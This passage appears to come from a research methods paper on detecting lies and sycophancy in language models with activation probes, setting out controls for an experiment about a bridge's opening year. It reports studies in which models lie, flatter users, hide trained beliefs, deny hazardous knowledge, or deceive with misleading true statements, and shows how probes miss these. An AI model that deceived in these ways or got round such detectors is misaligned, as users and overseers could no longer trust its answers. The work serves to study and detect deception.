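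The experimenter should test each intervention both from lying to sycophancy and from sycophancy to lying, since Pandey's results on a Mistral model depended on which behavior's direction was removed. The experimenter also needs to know how much overlap to expect between unrelated tasks. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, 13 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy in a small Gemma model were also among the top 15 for a question-answering task that involved judging correctness. When Pandey removed that judgment from the task, the overlap fell to 5 heads, still far more than expected by chance.

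A suitable comparison question would be what color the document says the bridge is. If the intervention also ruins the answers to that question, it has probably damaged the model's ability to read the document. Pandey's other control, intervening on random heads with outputs of the same size, would show whether any equally large disturbance has the same effect.

### When a probe reads the expected answer

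The experiment depends on measuring the error signal correctly. A probe trained only on honest runs could learn to read the year that the prompt calls for, and would then classify the liar's false year as true. This happened with some of the probes that Jayabahu fitted only on conversations with allies.

Jayabahu found that training a new probe for every prompt can also make a model's representation of the truth appear to change more than it does. A Llama-3.1-8B model received 14 differently worded instructions for dealing with rivals. Probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on answers to rivals, as if some wordings had almost reversed the representation. But a single probe, trained once on another wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so most of the apparent change came from the retraining. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed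 one 0.986, although both were perfect on answers to allies.

The controls are to train the probe on honest and lying runs together, so that the true and expected answers differ, and to report a fixed probe alongside any retrained ones. Retrained probes sometimes work better. When Jayabahu took probes trained on a task that stated the secret and applied them to one where the model had to infer it, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

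The experimenter should also have the model answer with a letter and change which letter stands for which year on every run. This stops the probe from succeeding by predicting the next word. Jayabahu used the same method for the secret bit.

### When a probe reads the role

The prompt for a lie contains a different instruction from the plain prompt, and a probe may detect this difference instead of the false answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues tested for this with 8,916 answers from three models, which played 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. At first, each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false answer followed a character prompt. Most of the eight existing probes in their main comparison did well on Llama-3.3-70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

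They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated which answers were true. Two probes then did worse than guessing. One fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the other, which reads the model's activations after the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

Three further tests helped explain the failures. In the first, earlier examples made the false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief. In the third, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answered either "(13)" or "[11]". Every existing probe but one scored below chance on this last test, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39, and the exception's scores were reversed on other tests.

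These probes had apparently learned to classify answers as true when they followed instructions. That would be especially misleading in the bridge experiment, where a lying model follows its instructions by writing 1931 and an honest model does so by writing 1937. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their work on role-play, where a truth probe might respond to how likely or coherent a statement is.

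von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. It still worked when both answers followed the same character prompt, and it scored 1.000 on all three further tests. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the training examples were designed to remove two of the three problems. The result on the characters is better evidence, since their prompts didn't resemble the training examples.

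A probe can pass all three tests and still be unreliable. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed them almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters, so it must have picked up something else that nobody has identified.

For the bridge, the control is to place both "1931" and "1937" after the same instruction to mislead and check that the probe still distinguishes them. The sycophancy and brochure prompts need the same control. The experimenter has to write one of the answers for the model, so these runs can test the probe but shouldn't count as examples of the model lying.

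The probe should also respond to the current answer, not to earlier dishonesty in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues include an exchange in which the model flatters a user who believes that stretching prevents all injuries. The model is then asked whether it used the word "smart", and it truthfully says yes. A probe that flagged this answer as a lie would be responding to the earlier flattery.

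### When a probe knows only one kind of lie

Making up a year is only one way to lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie told by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives AUROCs for a simple linear probe at two depths. The last column is for a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on, which is roughly the best any probe could do.

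| Kind of lie | A fifth of the way through the layers | Two-thirds of the way through | Trained on the same kind, at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about itself in a game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows a user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

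An AUROC of 0.13 is far from guessing, and reversing the probe's scores would give 0.87, but the experimenter would need labeled examples of that lie to know to reverse them. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way from direct fabrications. They also accept that differences between the training and test material probably contributed. For instance, a probe trained on invented details might score a short denial as honest because it contains none.

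The last column isn't an entirely fair comparison either. Those probes read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the previous reply was deceptive, while the simple probe read those from the reply itself. The information they found after the question may have been less available during the reply.

More varied training did not solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone, and on the full mixture. The best training set depended on the test and the layer, but it was never the full mixture. If a lie probe failed on sycophantic answers, that would therefore not show that lying and sycophancy are separate, because the same probe might also fail on other lies.

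As a control, the experiment should include several kinds of lie and report how well a probe transfers between them. This gives a baseline for judging transfer from lies to sycophantic answers, which means little on its own. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* uses the same kind of check, testing each probe on up to three kinds of lie that were missing from its training.

At least one of these kinds should be a lie that comes from training rather than from an instruction in the prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models. When the models were prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector that used activations or word probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because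 Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

Using the same false sentence in every case also leaves out deception that contains no falsehood. If engineers drew up the plans in 1931, a model could mislead the reader by writing only that the bridge "dates back to plans of 1931". Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A truth probe could work properly and still miss such deception. Testing for it requires a separate set of prompts, with the answers scored by what a reader would come to believe.

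### Whether probes measure belief at all

More basically, a probe that separates true from false statements may not detect the model's beliefs at all. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two well-known methods on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

The first method trains a probe on statements that people have labeled true or false. At the model's last layer, a probe trained on other topics judged scientific facts with 82.6% accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the statements, accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but the new probe still reached only 52.6% on the negated facts.

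The second method uses no labels. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, and trains it to make this quantity small:

*(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²*

Here *p* is the probe's score for the statement and *q* is its score for the negation. The first term makes the scores add up to 1, as probabilities should, and the second pushes one of them toward zero. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes satisfied both requirements but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for ordinary statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

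They argue that better data would not fully solve the problem, because other properties fit the same requirements. For example,

*P(true and widely believed) + P(false or not widely believed) = 1*

A probe for "true and widely believed" would pass the test for consistency. It would also do well on labeled data, since researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled.

Scores can be accurate without being the model's own judgments. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

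Adding negated statements to a probe's training examples can help, but it addresses only one of several confusions. Jayabahu cites 2024 work by Bürger and colleagues, who found that including negated statements separates a general truth direction from one that depends on whether a statement is negated. However, von Klinski and colleagues tested probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements, and these still scored 0.07 and 0.105 on the formatting test.

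*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this with a stricter standard. A probe must match the truth, work on new material, and find a direction that affects what the model writes. Only one tested method met all three requirements. Another found a direction that affected the output but did not generalize, so neither accuracy nor influence is enough alone.

Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models lack beliefs. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adds accuracy and coherence to the requirements of uniformity and use. Coherence requires the probe to give consistent results for a statement, its paraphrases, its negation and its combinations with other statements. All four requirements are matters of degree.

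Whether the model uses a state is the hardest thing to establish, because the state can become harder to read while the model's actions fit it better. In the maze game, a probe's accuracy in locating the model fell from 34.8% before the model reasoned to 13.1% afterward. Okcu and colleagues also measured how much worse each move was than the best move given what the probe read, on a scale inferred from the model's choices. That gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

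The bridge experiment uses an obscure bridge. Hardly anyone has a view about when it opened, so a probe can't succeed by detecting what most people believe. The probe could still detect which year appears in the document, so some documents should give the year indirectly, for example by saying that the bridge opened six years after the town hall, which opened in 1931. The model then has to work out 1937, while the only year in the document is the false one. A probe that still marks 1931 as the wrong year for the bridge, and marks "The bridge did not open in 1931" as true, must be detecting something closer to the model's own conclusion. Amplifying that signal would test whether the model uses it.
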